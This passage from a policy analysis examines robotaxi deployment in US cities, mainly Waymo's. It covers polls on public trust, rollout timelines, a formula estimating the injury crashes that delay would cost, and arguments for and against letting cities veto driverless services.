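We can't tell from these polls whether Cruise's concealment harmed trust more than the crash did. That would have required one survey just after the crash on October 2 and another after October 24, when the state accused the company of misrepresenting what had happened. AAA's survey came months after both. But San Francisco's voters clearly didn't hold the episode against driverless cars for long, since support was much higher less than two years later.

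The more recent incidents have had no clear effect on trust either. Waymo cars passed stopped school buses in Austin in the fall of 2025 and blocked San Francisco streets during a power outage that December. Crews had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times during the outage, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, and city supervisors held a hearing about it in March 2026. In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica. Yet by May, YouGov's national figures were better than in 2025, and San Franciscans who liked the cars outnumbered those who disliked them by more than two to one.

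Opinion might have improved even more without those incidents. These surveys all ended before November 2026, when California barred Waymo from its freeways, so they don't show how the public reacted.

### Attacks on the cars

In 2023, activists in San Francisco disabled robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their hoods to protest an upcoming state decision. Safe Street Rebel, the group behind the best-known campaign, also campaigned against ordinary cars and for public transit, though GrowSF calls the activists "anti-technology".

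Later attacks were more violent. In February 2024, a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown smashed an empty Waymo and set it on fire during Lunar New Year celebrations. In June 2025, people burned several Waymo cars in downtown Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids.

Some of the people involved surely resented robotaxis or the technology companies that own them. But an empty robotaxi is also an easy target, because it stops when someone stands in front of it and has no driver to fight back or get hurt. Protesters may also worry that police will ask for its camera footage. Crowds burned ordinary cars long before robotaxis existed, and neither the holiday crowd nor the immigration protest had gathered because of Waymo.

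The Chinatown fire happened during the period when support in San Francisco rose by 23 points, so attacks can become more serious even as the public becomes friendlier. A count of attacks also doesn't show how many people are hostile, because one person can carry out many of them. InsideEVs reported in December 2026 that one man in Denver had been throwing eggs at Waymo's cars for months.

### Polls where the cars have not been allowed

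Most polls from places still debating robotaxis came from one side of the debate. A union coalition, Labor United Against Waymo, paid for a survey of 500 Massachusetts voters in March 2026. Three-quarters opposed allowing driverless vehicles in the state and 68 percent supported requiring a human safety operator, according to MASSterList's *Speed bump for Waymo*. Two-thirds of Boston voters were opposed, but that figure would come from about 50 respondents unless the pollsters deliberately sampled more people in the city.

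The statewide result is still believable, because YouGov, which has no stake in the matter, found 61 percent opposition across the Northeast. In Illinois, almost two-thirds of voters in a Teamsters poll opposed allowing any driverless vehicles on the road, according to Capitol Fax's *ABATE, Teamsters release polls on driverless taxis* (2026). YouGov found 49 percent opposition in the Midwest. The Teamsters' question covered trucks as well as taxis, which may explain some of the difference.

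The technology industry also has favorable polls. Chamber of Progress' *D.C. Residents Concerned About Distracted Driving, Open To Driverless Cars* (2024) reported that 84 percent of Washington residents wanted the city to research new technologies that could reduce traffic deaths. After hearing about efficiency and lower emissions, 67 percent supported research into deploying AVs as part of the city's climate goals. Few people are likely to oppose research into saving lives, and neither result shows whether residents wanted Waymo to start carrying passengers.

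Waymo's spokesman, Ethan Teicher, dismissed the Massachusetts poll as the result of inexperience, saying that opinion "completely flips when people can access the technology". San Francisco's polls fit that claim, but the South, the region with the second most access, still opposes allowing the cars by 53 to 30 percent. People in New York have had little chance to change their minds. According to Vital City, Waymo's seven-month pilot there ended without a reported collision, but it involved eight test cars that nobody could hail.

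### What hearings add, and whom they miss

Hearings on robotaxis draw people with strong feelings or something to lose. The podcast host PJ Vogt went to two Boston council hearings that lasted about four hours each, according to GBH's *What will it take for driverless taxis to come to Boston* (2026). People who are only mildly in favor of robotaxis are unlikely to sit through a hearing that long.

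In YouGov's May poll, opponents of local driverless taxis outnumbered supporters by about 1.6 to 1. Among people who felt strongly, the ratio was nearly 4 to 1, with 30 percent strongly opposed and 8 percent strongly in favor. A hearing that attracted only people with strong views would sound far more hostile than the public is. In San Francisco the pattern had reversed by July 2025, when strong supporters outnumbered strong opponents by more than 2 to 1.

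Hearings also miss the undecided, who made up about a fifth of New Yorkers in the January poll. Petitions have the same weakness, and the number of signatures reflects how well a campaign was organized. The Independent Drivers Guild gathered more than 20,000 signatures in New York for a ban, while Waymo pointed to more than 40,000 Massachusetts voters who had signed in favor of AVs.

Research on other local issues suggests how poorly public hearings can represent local opinion. In *Who Participates in Local Government?*, Einstein, Palmer and Glick (2019) took thousands of comments from planning and zoning meetings in Massachusetts and matched the speakers to voter records. Speakers were more likely than other voters to be older, male, longtime residents and homeowners, and they opposed new housing far more than the general public did. Robotaxi hearings attract a different crowd, including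 ride-hailing drivers and disabled people who have trouble getting rides, so the bias may not be in the same direction.

Council members can still learn from a hearing how much a decision matters to people, which a poll that counts each person once would not measure. At the Minneapolis hearing, the Uber and Lyft driver Abdurshad Mohammed said his earnings pay for his family's groceries and rent, MPR News reported. Other residents said they had been in Ubers and Lyfts whose drivers broke traffic rules.

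### Does a fair process make people accept the result?

Psychologists have found that people judge a decision to be fairer if they had a chance to speak. Lind, Kanfer and Earley tested this in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990) by giving students a work target. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set it, some only afterward, and others not at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the process fairest, but those who spoke afterward, when it was too late to change the target, still rated it fairer than those who could not speak.

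People can consider a process fair and still reject its result. In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2019) ran many experiments on political decisions and found that fair procedures increased acceptance a little, but whether people liked the outcome mattered far more.

Neither study was about robotaxis. If the results carry over, a fair hearing won't persuade many drivers to accept losing their income. It might do more for residents with less at stake, who could accept either outcome but dislike having a company and a state agency decide without them. But people may not feel heard if they learn afterward that their argument could never have affected the decision, as with San Diego's protest to the state in 2026.

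### Do cities with more say show more trust?

In a simple comparison of San Francisco and New York, the city with more power over robotaxis shows less support for them. San Francisco could not refuse robotaxis, and two-thirds of its voters supported them by 2025. New York requires its own testing permit, and more of its residents wanted robotaxis to be illegal than legal. But New York has never had a robotaxi service, so the comparison can't separate the effect of local power from the effect of having the cars.

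Testing whether approval builds trust would require polls in cities that voted to allow a service and then had it for a year or two. None of these polls covers such a city. In most of the places where local officials have the most influence, no service has opened, and the cities with the most robotaxis had no power to refuse them.

Polling in the South doesn't settle the opposite idea, that imposing robotaxis on cities causes a backlash. Texas, Tennessee and Georgia all limit what cities can do about robotaxis, and support in the region is about the same as in the Midwest, where few people have a service nearby. Perhaps neither these limits nor experience with robotaxis has much effect on opinion. Or experience may have won some people over while resentment at having no choice put others off, leaving overall support unchanged. A regional poll with a few hundred respondents can't distinguish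 between these explanations.

The polls offer more evidence on whether people want a say than on whether having one would change their minds. Three in four Americans surveyed by Batur and Pendyala said communities should have a say in how AI is used in transportation, though the question was broad and "a say" could mean anything from a public meeting to a veto. People who had ridden in a driverless car were about three times as likely to trust the technology as people who hadn't, but just as likely to want communities to have a say. Cities may therefore keep asking for more control after their residents have come to like the cars, as San Diego's council did in September 2026, when Waymo was already carrying riders there.

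## How much does local approval slow a rollout, and what does delay cost?

State approval seems to have added little or no delay to Waymo's launch in San Diego. Four cities where local officials resisted robotaxis or never finished writing rules still have no service, but none of them has a working approval process whose length could be measured. At current crash rates, keeping a 200-car fleet out of a city for a year would probably cause between 3 and 29 extra injury crashes, depending mostly on how people traveled instead.

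### When ten cities got their first rides

The table covers only Waymo. It dates the start of public rides from the first ones without a human monitor, paid or free. "By" before a date means the step may have happened earlier.

| City | First testing | First driverless testing | First public driverless rides | Approval needed | Pauses and their causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | by 2017 | November 2017 | October 2020 | None from the city; self-certification to the state since 2018 | Freeway rides, 2026: cars in construction zones |
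| San Francisco | by 2015 | by March 2022 | late 2022 | Two state agencies | One day, December 2025: power outage. Freeway rides, 2026 |
| Los Angeles | by 2023 | by 2023 | 2023 | Two state agencies | June 2025: civil unrest. Freeway rides, 2026 |
| Austin | 2015 | by 2024 | March 2025 | None from the city; state authorization since May 2026 | Freeway rides, November 2026 |
| Atlanta | by 2025 | by June 2025 | June 2025 | None from the city | No pause for the school-bus recall |
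| San Diego | February 2025 | July 2026 | September 2026 | Two state agencies | State freeway order, November 2026 |
| New York | by August 2025 | None | None | City testing permit and a change in state law | Testing ended March 2026: permit expired |
| Washington | April 2024 (mapping) | None | None | New District law | No service to pause |
| Boston | by 2026 | None | None | No working process | No service to pause |
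| Minneapolis | by 2026 | None | None | State law disputed; no city permit | No service to pause |

IIHS gives the same opening years for Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, and says Waymo began limited service in Austin in 2024. San Diego's start date comes from a local blog, State of This City (2025), so it is less certain.

The wait between driverless testing and public rides fell from almost three years in Phoenix to eight weeks in San Diego, even though San Diego required approval from two state agencies and Phoenix required none. In Nashville, where the city had no say, the wait was about two months in 2026. The year of the launch seems to have mattered much more than the type of approval.

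In San Francisco, only Waymo's employees could ride without a human monitor for about eight months of 2022. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) let the company carry the public that November, but Waymo could not charge for those rides until August 2023. The wait to charge fares probably did more harm to Waymo's revenue than to the city's safety, since a free ride can replace a human-driven trip as well as a paid one can.

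An average of completed launches would leave out the longest waits, those in the four cities that still have no service. Waymo took about 19 months from its first test drives in San Diego to its first public riders there. By early December 2026, 32 months had passed since mapping began in Washington, and the bill that failed in November would probably not have brought paid service there before 2028 even if it had passed.

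### San Diego opened at the same time as Tampa

California's 28-week permit review does not seem to have delayed Waymo in San Diego. Waymo went from driverless testing in July 2026 to public rides in September in San Diego, Tampa and Denver, and only San Diego required the state's permits. If the review had been holding Waymo back, Tampa and Denver should have opened first.

Waymo's timing also suggests that it was not waiting for the permit. California's DMV approved driverless cars for San Diego in November 2025, but Waymo then took 68 days to file with the commission. It had taken eight and nine days for its 2024 and 2025 expansions, according to the dates in Huneycutt's letter. Waymo did not announce driverless testing in San Diego until July.

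The review may still have delayed Waymo by a few weeks. The company had told CBS News that it would take its first San Diego riders in "mid-2026". It may also have scheduled its driverless testing around when it expected the state to decide.

Local protests don't explain why the San Diego review took so long. The CPUC (2025) approved Waymo's expansion to San José in eight weeks after receiving no protests, but its review of the 2024 expansion into Los Angeles took only six weeks despite protests. In San Diego, staff waited 13 weeks before asking Waymo about children riding alone and about major disruptions, then took another 13 weeks after the company answered.

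San Francisco's city-owned airport started a pilot in September 2025 to check Waymo's cars on its roads, and let Waymo carry selected passengers from January 29, 2026 (SFO, 2026). This local approval took four to five months, not counting any negotiations before the pilot. Approval for a whole city could take longer because there are far more streets to check and many more people who might object.

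### Technology, demand, vehicles and snow

Rollouts in the first cities were slow partly because the technology was new. The Conversation dates the first fully driverless tests to 2017 in Phoenix and 2020 in San Francisco. Waymo was still developing the basic software in Phoenix, but it had years of driverless experience by the time it came to Nashville.

Companies also choose where to launch first. Seven of Waymo's 15 markets are in Arizona, Texas, Georgia and Tennessee, where it did not need a city's approval. Launches may be faster there partly because companies send cars and staff where they expect to be able to use them.

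Demand also affects the order in which cities open. Waymo's Aman Nalavade told Government Technology that San Diego was among the top 15 US cities for ride-hailing demand, which would help the company fill its cars. But New York is the country's largest ride-hailing market, and *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026) attributes Waymo's absence there to politics rather than technology. If demand alone determined the order, New York would probably have been among the first cities to open.

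Waymo may also have been short of vehicles. It had relied mostly on modified Jaguars, and had only about 300 of its new Ojai vans in service in August 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026). A shortage could help explain why Waymo spent about six months gradually admitting riders in Dallas and Houston, which had no power to delay the service, but only six weeks in San Diego.

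All four cities without a service get snow. Kothari says weather and road conditions in New York and Detroit could be a much harder test for robotaxis. There is still little public evidence of how robotaxis perform in snow, so earlier permission might not have brought an early service to Boston or Minneapolis.

### Refusals are different from pauses

Most pauses after incidents have been short or have affected only part of a service, with Cruise's shutdown the main exception. San Francisco's power outage stopped Waymo for a day, and the first freeway pause in 2026 lasted about ten weeks. Waymo suspended service in Los Angeles during the unrest there in June 2025, and *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) shows that the company's trips across California dipped that month.

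Those pauses came from the companies or the state, not from a city's refusal. In Washington, by contrast, unfinished rules and a failed bill caused the delay, while in New York the causes were state law and political opposition. Counting every month without service as an approval delay would mean blaming local government for Cruise's collapse.

### A formula for the cost of delay

Suppose a fleet drives M million miles a year and has a injury crashes per million miles. Human drivers have h. If a share s of the fleet's miles replaces human driving, people drive sM million fewer miles, on which they would have had shM injury crashes. The robotaxis have aM. The difference is the number of crashes the fleet avoids in a year:

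crashes avoided = M(sh − a)

Waymo's current figures are 3.77 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers (h) and 0.67 for its robotaxis (a). If every robotaxi mile replaces a human-driven one (s = 1), each million robotaxi miles avoids 3.10 injury crashes. The gain falls to zero if only 18 percent of robotaxi miles replace human-driven ones (s = a ÷ h = 0.18). The independent IIHS estimate of 81 percent fewer injury crashes would put that threshold at 19 percent.

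Waymo estimated in June 2026 that its cars prevented thirteen injury crashes a week while driving more than 4 million miles, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). That estimate fits the formula only if s is about 1. With s at 1, the formula gives 12.4 for exactly 4 million miles. Waymo is comparing its cars with people driving the same distance, which is a fair way to compare drivers but overstates the crashes a city avoids if some of those miles replace no human driving.

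### How much human driving does a robotaxi replace?

An empty robotaxi can still crash, but it isn't carrying anyone who would otherwise have driven. Waymo's cars in California had a rider aboard for about 52 percent of their miles in the third quarter of 2026. If every rider would otherwise have driven the same distance alone, s would be 0.52.

Replacing an Uber saves more human driving, because Ubers also travel empty. Abdelhalim cites research that puts the empty share above 40 percent for conventional ride-hailing. At 40 percent, 52 miles with a passenger replace about 87 miles of human driving (52 ÷ 0.6), so s is 0.87. Streetsblog SF (2026) says both kinds of service travel almost half their miles without passengers, which would bring s close to 1.

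Other riders would have taken a bus or walked. Researchers at the University of California, Davis, found that 47 percent of the Uber and Lyft trips they studied in California from 2018 and 2019 replaced public transit, carpooling, walking or cycling, and almost 6 percent would not have happened otherwise, according to Streetsblog California's *Half of Uber, Lyft Trips Replace More Sustainable Options* (2024). If the remaining 47 percent all replaced car trips and robotaxi rides followed the same pattern, s would be 0.52 × 0.47, or about 0.24.

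The next table is based on a fleet of 200 cars that together drive about 11 million miles a year. It uses Waymo's rates for crashes causing serious injury or death, which are 0.21 per million miles for human drivers and 0.01 for Waymo's cars.

| What the robotaxi miles replace | s | Injury crashes avoided per year | Serious crashes avoided per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driving, mile for mile | 1.00 | 34 | 2.2 |
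| Uber and Lyft trips, with their empty miles | 0.87 | 29 | 1.9 |
| Trips in riders' own cars | 0.52 | 14 | 1.1 |
| The mix in the Davis study | 0.24 | 3 | 0.4 |
| Break-even for all injury crashes | 0.18 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Mostly transit, walking and new trips | 0.10 | −3 | 0.1 |

A six-month delay would halve these figures. In the last row, the fleet adds minor injuries but still slightly reduces serious ones, though Waymo's serious-crash rate is based on only about three crashes.

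The Davis mix is probably too pessimistic for a city that already has Uber, because some robotaxi riders would otherwise have used it. Walking trips also tend to be short, so they account for a smaller share of miles than of trips. But not all robotaxi trips replace Uber trips. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) compared 268 Uber customers who had started using Waymo with customers in the same markets who hadn't. Uber trips fell about 13 to 14 percent in both groups, while the Waymo users' total ride-hailing trips rose 11 percent. Some of those extra rides may have replaced drives in their own cars. The Waymo users were also unusually heavy riders who had chosen to try it, so the comparison cannot show what Waymo caused.

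Better estimates of s will need newer studies. Most earlier studies surveyed people with little or no experience of autonomous vehicles, according to NCST's *Scaling Shared Autonomous Vehicle Services*, a description of planned research at Davis.

Local crash rates can matter as much as s. With s at 0.52, the same fleet would avoid about 31 injury crashes a year at San Francisco's rates but only about 5 at Los Angeles's or Phoenix's. In Los Angeles, the fleet would avoid injury crashes only if s were above 0.35. The results also depend on Waymo's adjustment for crashes by human drivers that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the estimate for s at 0.52 falls from 14 crashes avoided to about 7, and the estimate for s at 0.24 changes from 3 crashes avoided to a small increase in crashes.

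The first months of a service are probably worth less than later ones. Abdelhalim found that Waymo's California cars carried passengers for only 36 percent of their miles in the first month of commercial service, compared with 55 to 57 percent in the second half of 2025. At 36 percent, a year of driving would avoid about 8 injury crashes instead of 14, even if every rider would otherwise have driven.

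### Does delay cost lives?

Axios reports that Waymo promotes its safety research to lawmakers and that some doctors call autonomous vehicles a public health imperative. The public health argument is sound if robotaxis replace enough human driving, but a delay in a single city would have a small expected effect on deaths.

Human drivers would be in about 0.24 fatal crashes over the 200-car fleet's yearly mileage, at the IIHS rate for urban streets. If the robotaxis were never in a fatal crash and replaced human driving mile for mile, a one-year delay would mean about one extra fatal crash for every four cities that waited. With s at 0.52, it would mean about one for every eight.

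At 4 million miles a week nationwide, the same assumptions give 4.6 fatal crashes avoided a year if s is 1, and 2.4 if s is 0.52. But Waymo has had two fatal crashes in about 220 million miles, and using that record with s at 0.52 leaves only about half a crash avoided a year, which is far too few to distinguish from none. The evidence that delay leads to more serious injuries is stronger, and the expected number of deaths from delay would grow with the fleet.

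A city's refusal may also move the safety benefit elsewhere. If Waymo is short of vehicles, cars it can't use in Washington can carry people in Atlanta. Washington would lose the benefit, but the country might lose little or none of it. The national loss would be larger once Waymo had more cars than it could use in the cities that allow them.

The formula covers only crashes. A blind person who can't get a reliable ride is also worse off during a delay, while a ride-hailing driver may keep income that would have gone to robotaxis.

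### The cost of starting too early

Delay prevents injuries if a company's cars aren't safe enough. With s at 0.52, a company with half the human injury crash rate would avoid less than one injury crash a year with the same 200 cars. Waymo's results therefore can't justify rushing the approval of a company that doesn't publish its mileage.

Zoox ran 55 to 57 percent of its California miles empty in May and June 2026, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Operating activity*. If all its riders would otherwise have driven themselves, its injury crash rate per mile would need to be about 56 percent below the human rate to avoid increasing the total number of injury crashes.

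Waiting can spare a city some early mistakes. For example, services that opened in 2026 did so after Waymo's first school-bus recall, although that fix didn't end the violations. The advantage is temporary, because cities that opened sooner get the software updates too. If every city waited, companies would have fewer miles of driving in which to find faults.

A failure in one city can also end service in others. In August 2023, companies were still expanding to more cities despite Cruise's collision with a fire truck, according to Scientific American's *‘Robo-Taxi Takeover’ Hits Speed Bumps*. When California suspended Cruise's permits that October, the company also stopped its driverless service in Phoenix and Austin.

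When Cruise left, Phoenix riders could switch to Waymo, but Waymo's service with Uber did not open in Austin until March 2025, just over 16 months later. That gap was about twice as long as the longest of the commission's four Waymo reviews in California. Without Cruise's mileage, nobody can calculate whether the absence of Cruise's cars led to more or fewer injuries in Austin.

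## Should a city be able to say no?

City associations often ask for something short of a veto. The League of Minnesota Cities, which has 842 members, told legislators it supported a statewide framework for autonomous vehicles but objected to a section of the bill, HF 3513, that would have barred local licenses, permits and fees. San Diego's council went further in September 2026 and asked for the power to decide whether driverless cars operate at all. The two requests can amount to the same thing, because a city that is free to refuse a license can block the service.

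### Risks that residents did not choose

In its *Robotaxi Open Letter*, a drivers' union argued that the public should not become "unwilling test subjects in a corporate robotaxi experiment". Passengers consent by choosing to ride, but pedestrians cannot opt out of sharing the street with robotaxis. The letter also cites research in which pedestrian-detection software missed children and people with darker skin more often than others. Some groups could face a higher risk even if the average crash rate is low.

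But pedestrians never agreed to human drivers either. Bryant Walker Smith (2026), a law professor who generally defends state and local authority over AVs, reminded senators in *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record* that about a hundred people die on US roads every day. He said nobody should pretend this is acceptable. Mothers Against Drunk Driving, which backed Waymo's expansion in San Diego, and the doctors who call AVs a public health imperative go further and say governments should let the cars in sooner. If Waymo's injury record holds in a new city, refusing the cars leaves pedestrians exposed to more danger from human drivers.

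David Zipper (2026) urged cities to resist enthusiasm for robotaxis in *Cities Like NYC Shouldn’t Fall For Robotaxi Hype*. Zipper, a senior fellow at the MIT Mobility Initiative, also contrasted companies' promises to cities with what city leaders want, telling The Washington Post that it was "pretty striking that the leaders of these urban areas don't really want them" (reproduced by MIT News). That reluctance deserves attention, but it is weak evidence about safety because officials hear about blocked fire engines but not about crashes that were avoided.

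The Autopian, a car website that discussed Zipper's doubts, agreed that redesigning cities around less driving would save more lives. It supported robotaxis anyway because it thought such a redesign would be much harder in the United States, and because Waymo's data, though inconclusive, suggested that its cars did better than people in some situations.

Jeffrey Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transportation agency from 2019 to 2024, is skeptical for a different reason. He often rides in Waymos and thinks they are good at not hitting things. But he said the relevant question was whether AVs would make traffic deaths in cities less likely, and that so far the answer was no (BikePortland's *City Council cold on robotaxi bill as lawmakers set vote*). Waymo has far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but it hasn't driven enough miles to support a firm yes or no on deaths.

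The consent argument is therefore weak against Waymo, at least on crashes, but much stronger against a company that doesn't publish its mileage, because residents can't tell whether its cars make them safer. A council vote also gives only collective consent. If the council refuses robotaxis, a resident who would rather cross in front of one than in front of a tired human driver has no individual choice, just as an opponent has none if the council approves them.

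### Who knows the streets, and who can judge the car?

A 2024 bill by state senator Dave Cortese would have let California cities run their own permit programs. Cortese said it would return control to communities "who know their streets best", Teslarati reported. When something goes wrong, people call their city council member rather than a distant federal agency, said Stephanie Dock of Washington, DC's transportation department. Her counterpart in Nashville, Diana Alarcon, learned from a newspaper that autonomous vehicles were coming and saw them on the road the next day. Both spoke at a conference covered in Route Fifty's *City officials plead for more say in how AVs are deployed*.

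Local knowledge is useful for choosing loading zones and for checking what companies say about their emergency procedures. NACTO points out that police and fire crews can confirm or discredit these claims because they have seen the cars at real emergencies.

None of this qualifies a council to judge driving software. When Portland, Oregon, discussed a state robotaxi bill in early 2026, one councilor worried about surveillance and another wanted to halt the cars completely. Olivia Clark, who chaired the committee, said, "I'm resistant to change and not really into this." Voters can elect someone who feels that way, but her reaction has no bearing on whether a car brakes in time. Technical evidence can also mislead experts. Researchers took weeks to retract the Hunter College comparison of Waymo with New York's professional drivers, and a council could easily have voted in the meantime.

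Some city officials would rather leave this judgment to others. Will Carry of New York City's transportation department suggested that the federal government certify cars as "really ready" for the country's most difficult streets. No such certification exists, so for now, if a city doesn't make the judgment, its state usually does.

States have struggled too. For *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy*, a review commissioned by Washington's transportation department, Buckley, Wu and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven state agencies. The agencies wanted detailed operating data but had difficulty getting useful information out of it. The researchers also talked to officials in Austin, Seattle, San Francisco and Phoenix, and found no established best practice for cities that want to regulate AVs. The city officials wanted states to build a shared framework that took urban problems seriously.

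Any regulator would struggle to judge the software in advance. Smith and Wansley (2026), in *Regulating Robotaxis*, explain that a system can handle routine driving and still be unsafe in rare situations, so federal and state agencies have come to rely on monitoring incidents and responding to them. A city can help with this even though it lacks engineers, because its dispatchers and bus drivers are often the first to see an incident.

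San Francisco's 2025 power outage shows what can happen when those who warn of a danger can't make a company address it. A year earlier, according to Smith, a federal advisory committee had warned that AVs might fail at dark traffic signals and stop in dangerous places when an outage slowed their contact with remote staff. The city had been warning about stalled cars since 2023. Neither the committee nor the city could make Waymo prepare for a blackout, and the state agencies that regulated the company didn't get it to fix the problem in time. A veto would have given the city some authority to act on its warning, but the state could also have acted on it.

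### Does the power to refuse produce data and repairs?

NACTO tells cities to ask companies for their fleet size, miles with and without passengers, and records of incidents and trips. It expects companies to refuse unless a rule requires them to share. That fits Tumlin's experience in San Francisco. He said the city received no data from Waymo, which made it hard to plan for pickups, emergency crews and disabled riders.

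California already collects much of the data San Francisco lacks. The Public Utilities Commission requires companies with deployment permits to submit data on every ride and ride request, according to Smith and Wansley. The state could give cities prompt access to these records without giving them a veto. Tumlin's complaint is good evidence that voluntary data sharing has failed in San Francisco, but it doesn't show that the city needs a veto.

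New York is the closest thing to a test. Waymo needed a city permit there and filed reports, while Tesla needed no permit and filed none. The comparison is small, and neither company was carrying the public, but it suggests that a legal requirement gets companies to report information they would not share voluntarily.

Companies can also benefit from cooperating with cities. Before a baseball all-star game and Taylor Swift's concerts, Seattle's scooter companies shared data and planned with the city, and their ridership jumped. Uber and Lyft didn't, and their cars got stuck in traffic, a Seattle official told Route Fifty. Zoox has a "no surprises" policy of talking to local officials before it announces plans for a new city, even though most cities don't regulate it (CoMotion's *From Deploying Robotaxis to White House Policy*). Cooperation is harder to get when it costs money, as Austin's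 school district found.

A veto gives a city more leverage the more a company wants its market. Operators told Buckley and colleagues that they would give low priority to regions whose rules made them too expensive. New York could probably get concessions that a suburb of 30,000 people could not, because a company can skip the suburb. The operators also said they could work under strict or loose rules if the rules were stable. A veto that each new council could use differently might deter a company before it spent anything on a depot.

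Another weakness of an entry veto is that a city uses it before the cars have made any mistakes on its streets. Waymo had been carrying public passengers in Austin for about six months when the school-bus violations came to light, and a council with a one-time vote would already have cast it. To force a fix, the city would need the power to withdraw its approval or restrict the service later.

*Four Bad Arguments Against Waymo*, published by the Manhattan Institute, a think tank that supports deployment, argues that automation makes control easier because "a networked fleet can be monitored, constrained, and shut down." The technology does allow this, but someone also needs the legal authority to order a restriction or shutdown. California's DMV has that authority, while Texas usually has to let a company try to fix the problem first. A city veto would therefore add more protection in Texas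 than in California.

### Jobs, and who gets heard

Bill Davis, the Teamsters leader who opposed Washington's robotaxi bill, accused technology companies of trying to "steamroll cities into changing laws" at the expense of professional drivers, Axios reported. His accusation implies a reasonable claim about democracy, that how a community balances cheaper rides against drivers' incomes is a political choice, even if the engineering improves.

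The balance also differs by city. Vital City argues that ride-hailing is part-time, short-term work in most of Waymo's cities, but not in New York. Drivers there receive about 75 to 80 percent of the base fare for an Uber or Lyft trip, according to Smith and Wansley, though they have to pay for the car out of it. A company that removes the driver is competing for most of that money. Vital City would let robotaxi companies prove their service in New York, but would make them buy taxi medallions, the licenses that allow cabs to operate, from drivers. This would compensate some of the people who stood to lose, but not Uber drivers who don't own a medallion.

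The usual objection to letting cities say no is that a small group with a lot to lose will defeat a large group whose members would each gain a little. Drivers have more reason than occasional riders to attend a hearing. The official record of the Oregon hearing listed 60 people against the bill and 14 in favor.

Cities have protected established businesses before. Many limited the number of taxis, saying this would reduce congestion and protect drivers' pay. Smith and Wansley write that with competitors shut out, the taxi industry had little reason to improve, and startups introduced hailing by app instead. But they also write that after many American cities deregulated taxis between the 1960s and the 1980s, fares rose, service got worse, and most of the large cities that had deregulated brought the rules back. A limit that helps drivers can also serve a public purpose, so drivers' support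 for a rule doesn't prove it is a bad one.

State legislatures are as susceptible to organized interests as city councils are. Unions helped stop AV bills in at least eight states in 2026. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, warned Democrats that if they don't want to lose the technology's benefits, "they're going to have to say no to the Teamsters." Companies also lobby states, and their goals differ. Uber has been pushing for laws that require networks to mix robotaxis with human drivers, which would suit its business. Moving the decision to the state changes which groups have the advantage, but there is little evidence that it gives ordinary riders more influence.

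Supporters of state control point out that voters elect legislators as well as councils. A legislature also represents commuters and people in neighboring towns, who have no vote in the city but may want to ride there. But legislators can burden streets far from where their own voters live. None of the Oregon bill's eight sponsors represented Portland, where Waymo wanted to start.

A city may not have a single view. Minneapolis voters elected both the council that passed a human-monitor rule and the mayor who vetoed it, saying it didn't make sense (Longworth (2026), *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto*). Local attitudes also change over time. Matthew Wansley, formerly the top lawyer at NuTonomy, remembers the city and state as open-minded when the startup wanted to test AVs in Boston in 2016. By 2025, Boston councilors were considering a rule that would have made a driverless service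 impossible.

### Why disability groups are divided

When a city refuses robotaxis, blind people whom drivers turn away because of their guide dogs have to wait longer for a better service. But approval may not help wheelchair users. Cassie Wilson, who uses a wheelchair and works for the advocacy group 1000 Friends of Oregon, told legislators there that robotaxis were "another transportation service that people like me cannot actually use." Waymo said it would refer riders who needed help to other services, but Wilson called those services unusable or unreliable.

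Robotaxis could leave some disabled people worse off. Tumlin said they were eroding San Francisco's regulated taxi fleet, which has been the main way the city serves people with disabilities. He gave no figures, and Uber and Lyft had been taking riders from taxis for years, so it is hard to say how much of the decline robotaxis caused.

Wheelchair Travel opposes state laws that take power from cities without requiring accessible service. Missouri's failed bill, for example, doesn't contain the words "wheelchair" or "disability". The site would accept state control if the law required a share of accessible vehicles and comparable waiting times. A veto would therefore help only if a city used it to bargain for accessible cars.

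### Trips that cross city lines

The Greater Washington Board of Trade complains in *Autonomous Vehicles Need a Clear Path Forward in Greater Washington* that the District, Maryland and Virginia make transportation decisions separately even though their economy functions as one region. A Massachusetts bill would rule out municipal bans "to prevent a patchwork approach from emerging", according to a summary quoted in the Worcester Business Journal.

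A few refusals can block a disproportionate share of a region's trips. Suppose the cities that refuse account for a fifth of the places where trips start and end. If trips connected places at random, only 64 percent (0.8 × 0.8) would both start and end in cities that had agreed, so the refusals would block more than a third. The real loss would probably be smaller, since many trips are short and stay within one city. It could be larger if the cities that refused also barred robotaxis from driving through, especially if one of them were at the center of the region.

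Companies also leave gaps in service when they open in only part of a region. They can close those gaps when they are ready, but a gap created by a city council lasts until the council reverses its decision.

Dozens of rulebooks, each with its own approval, would also raise operators' costs. The operators that Buckley and colleagues interviewed already face high costs in each new region. A hypothetical approval costing $500,000 in staff time and legal fees would add $2,500 per car for a company bringing 200 cars and $25,000 per car for a rival bringing 20.

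Robotaxis may already tend toward monopoly. A larger fleet usually has a car closer to the next rider, so it wastes fewer miles, and it can spread the cost of its software over more trips. Smith and Wansley want regulators to keep entry open for this reason, and Uber made a similar complaint about Washington's bill. But a single set of statewide rules can also favor one company, as New Jersey's proposed sensor rule would by shutting out Tesla. The industry wants to go beyond state rules to a national framework, which Jeff Farrah requested on its behalf before the Senate (*Testimony of Jeff Farrah*, 2026).

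The regional argument is strong against letting every suburb refuse service or write its own technical standards, but weaker against letting a large central city, or several cities together, decide. No US region has tried local vetoes for robotaxis, so nobody has measured how many trips or competitors a region would lose under them.

### Can cities learn from one another's choices?

Charles Allen, who wrote Washington's failed bill, saw an advantage in being a "second mover" that could learn from earlier deployments, according to the Eno Center for Transportation. St. Paul's approach differs from Minneapolis's because its council president, Rebecca Noecker, proposed a study first (MPR News' *St. Paul council members join Minneapolis in push for regulating driverless rideshare* (2026)).

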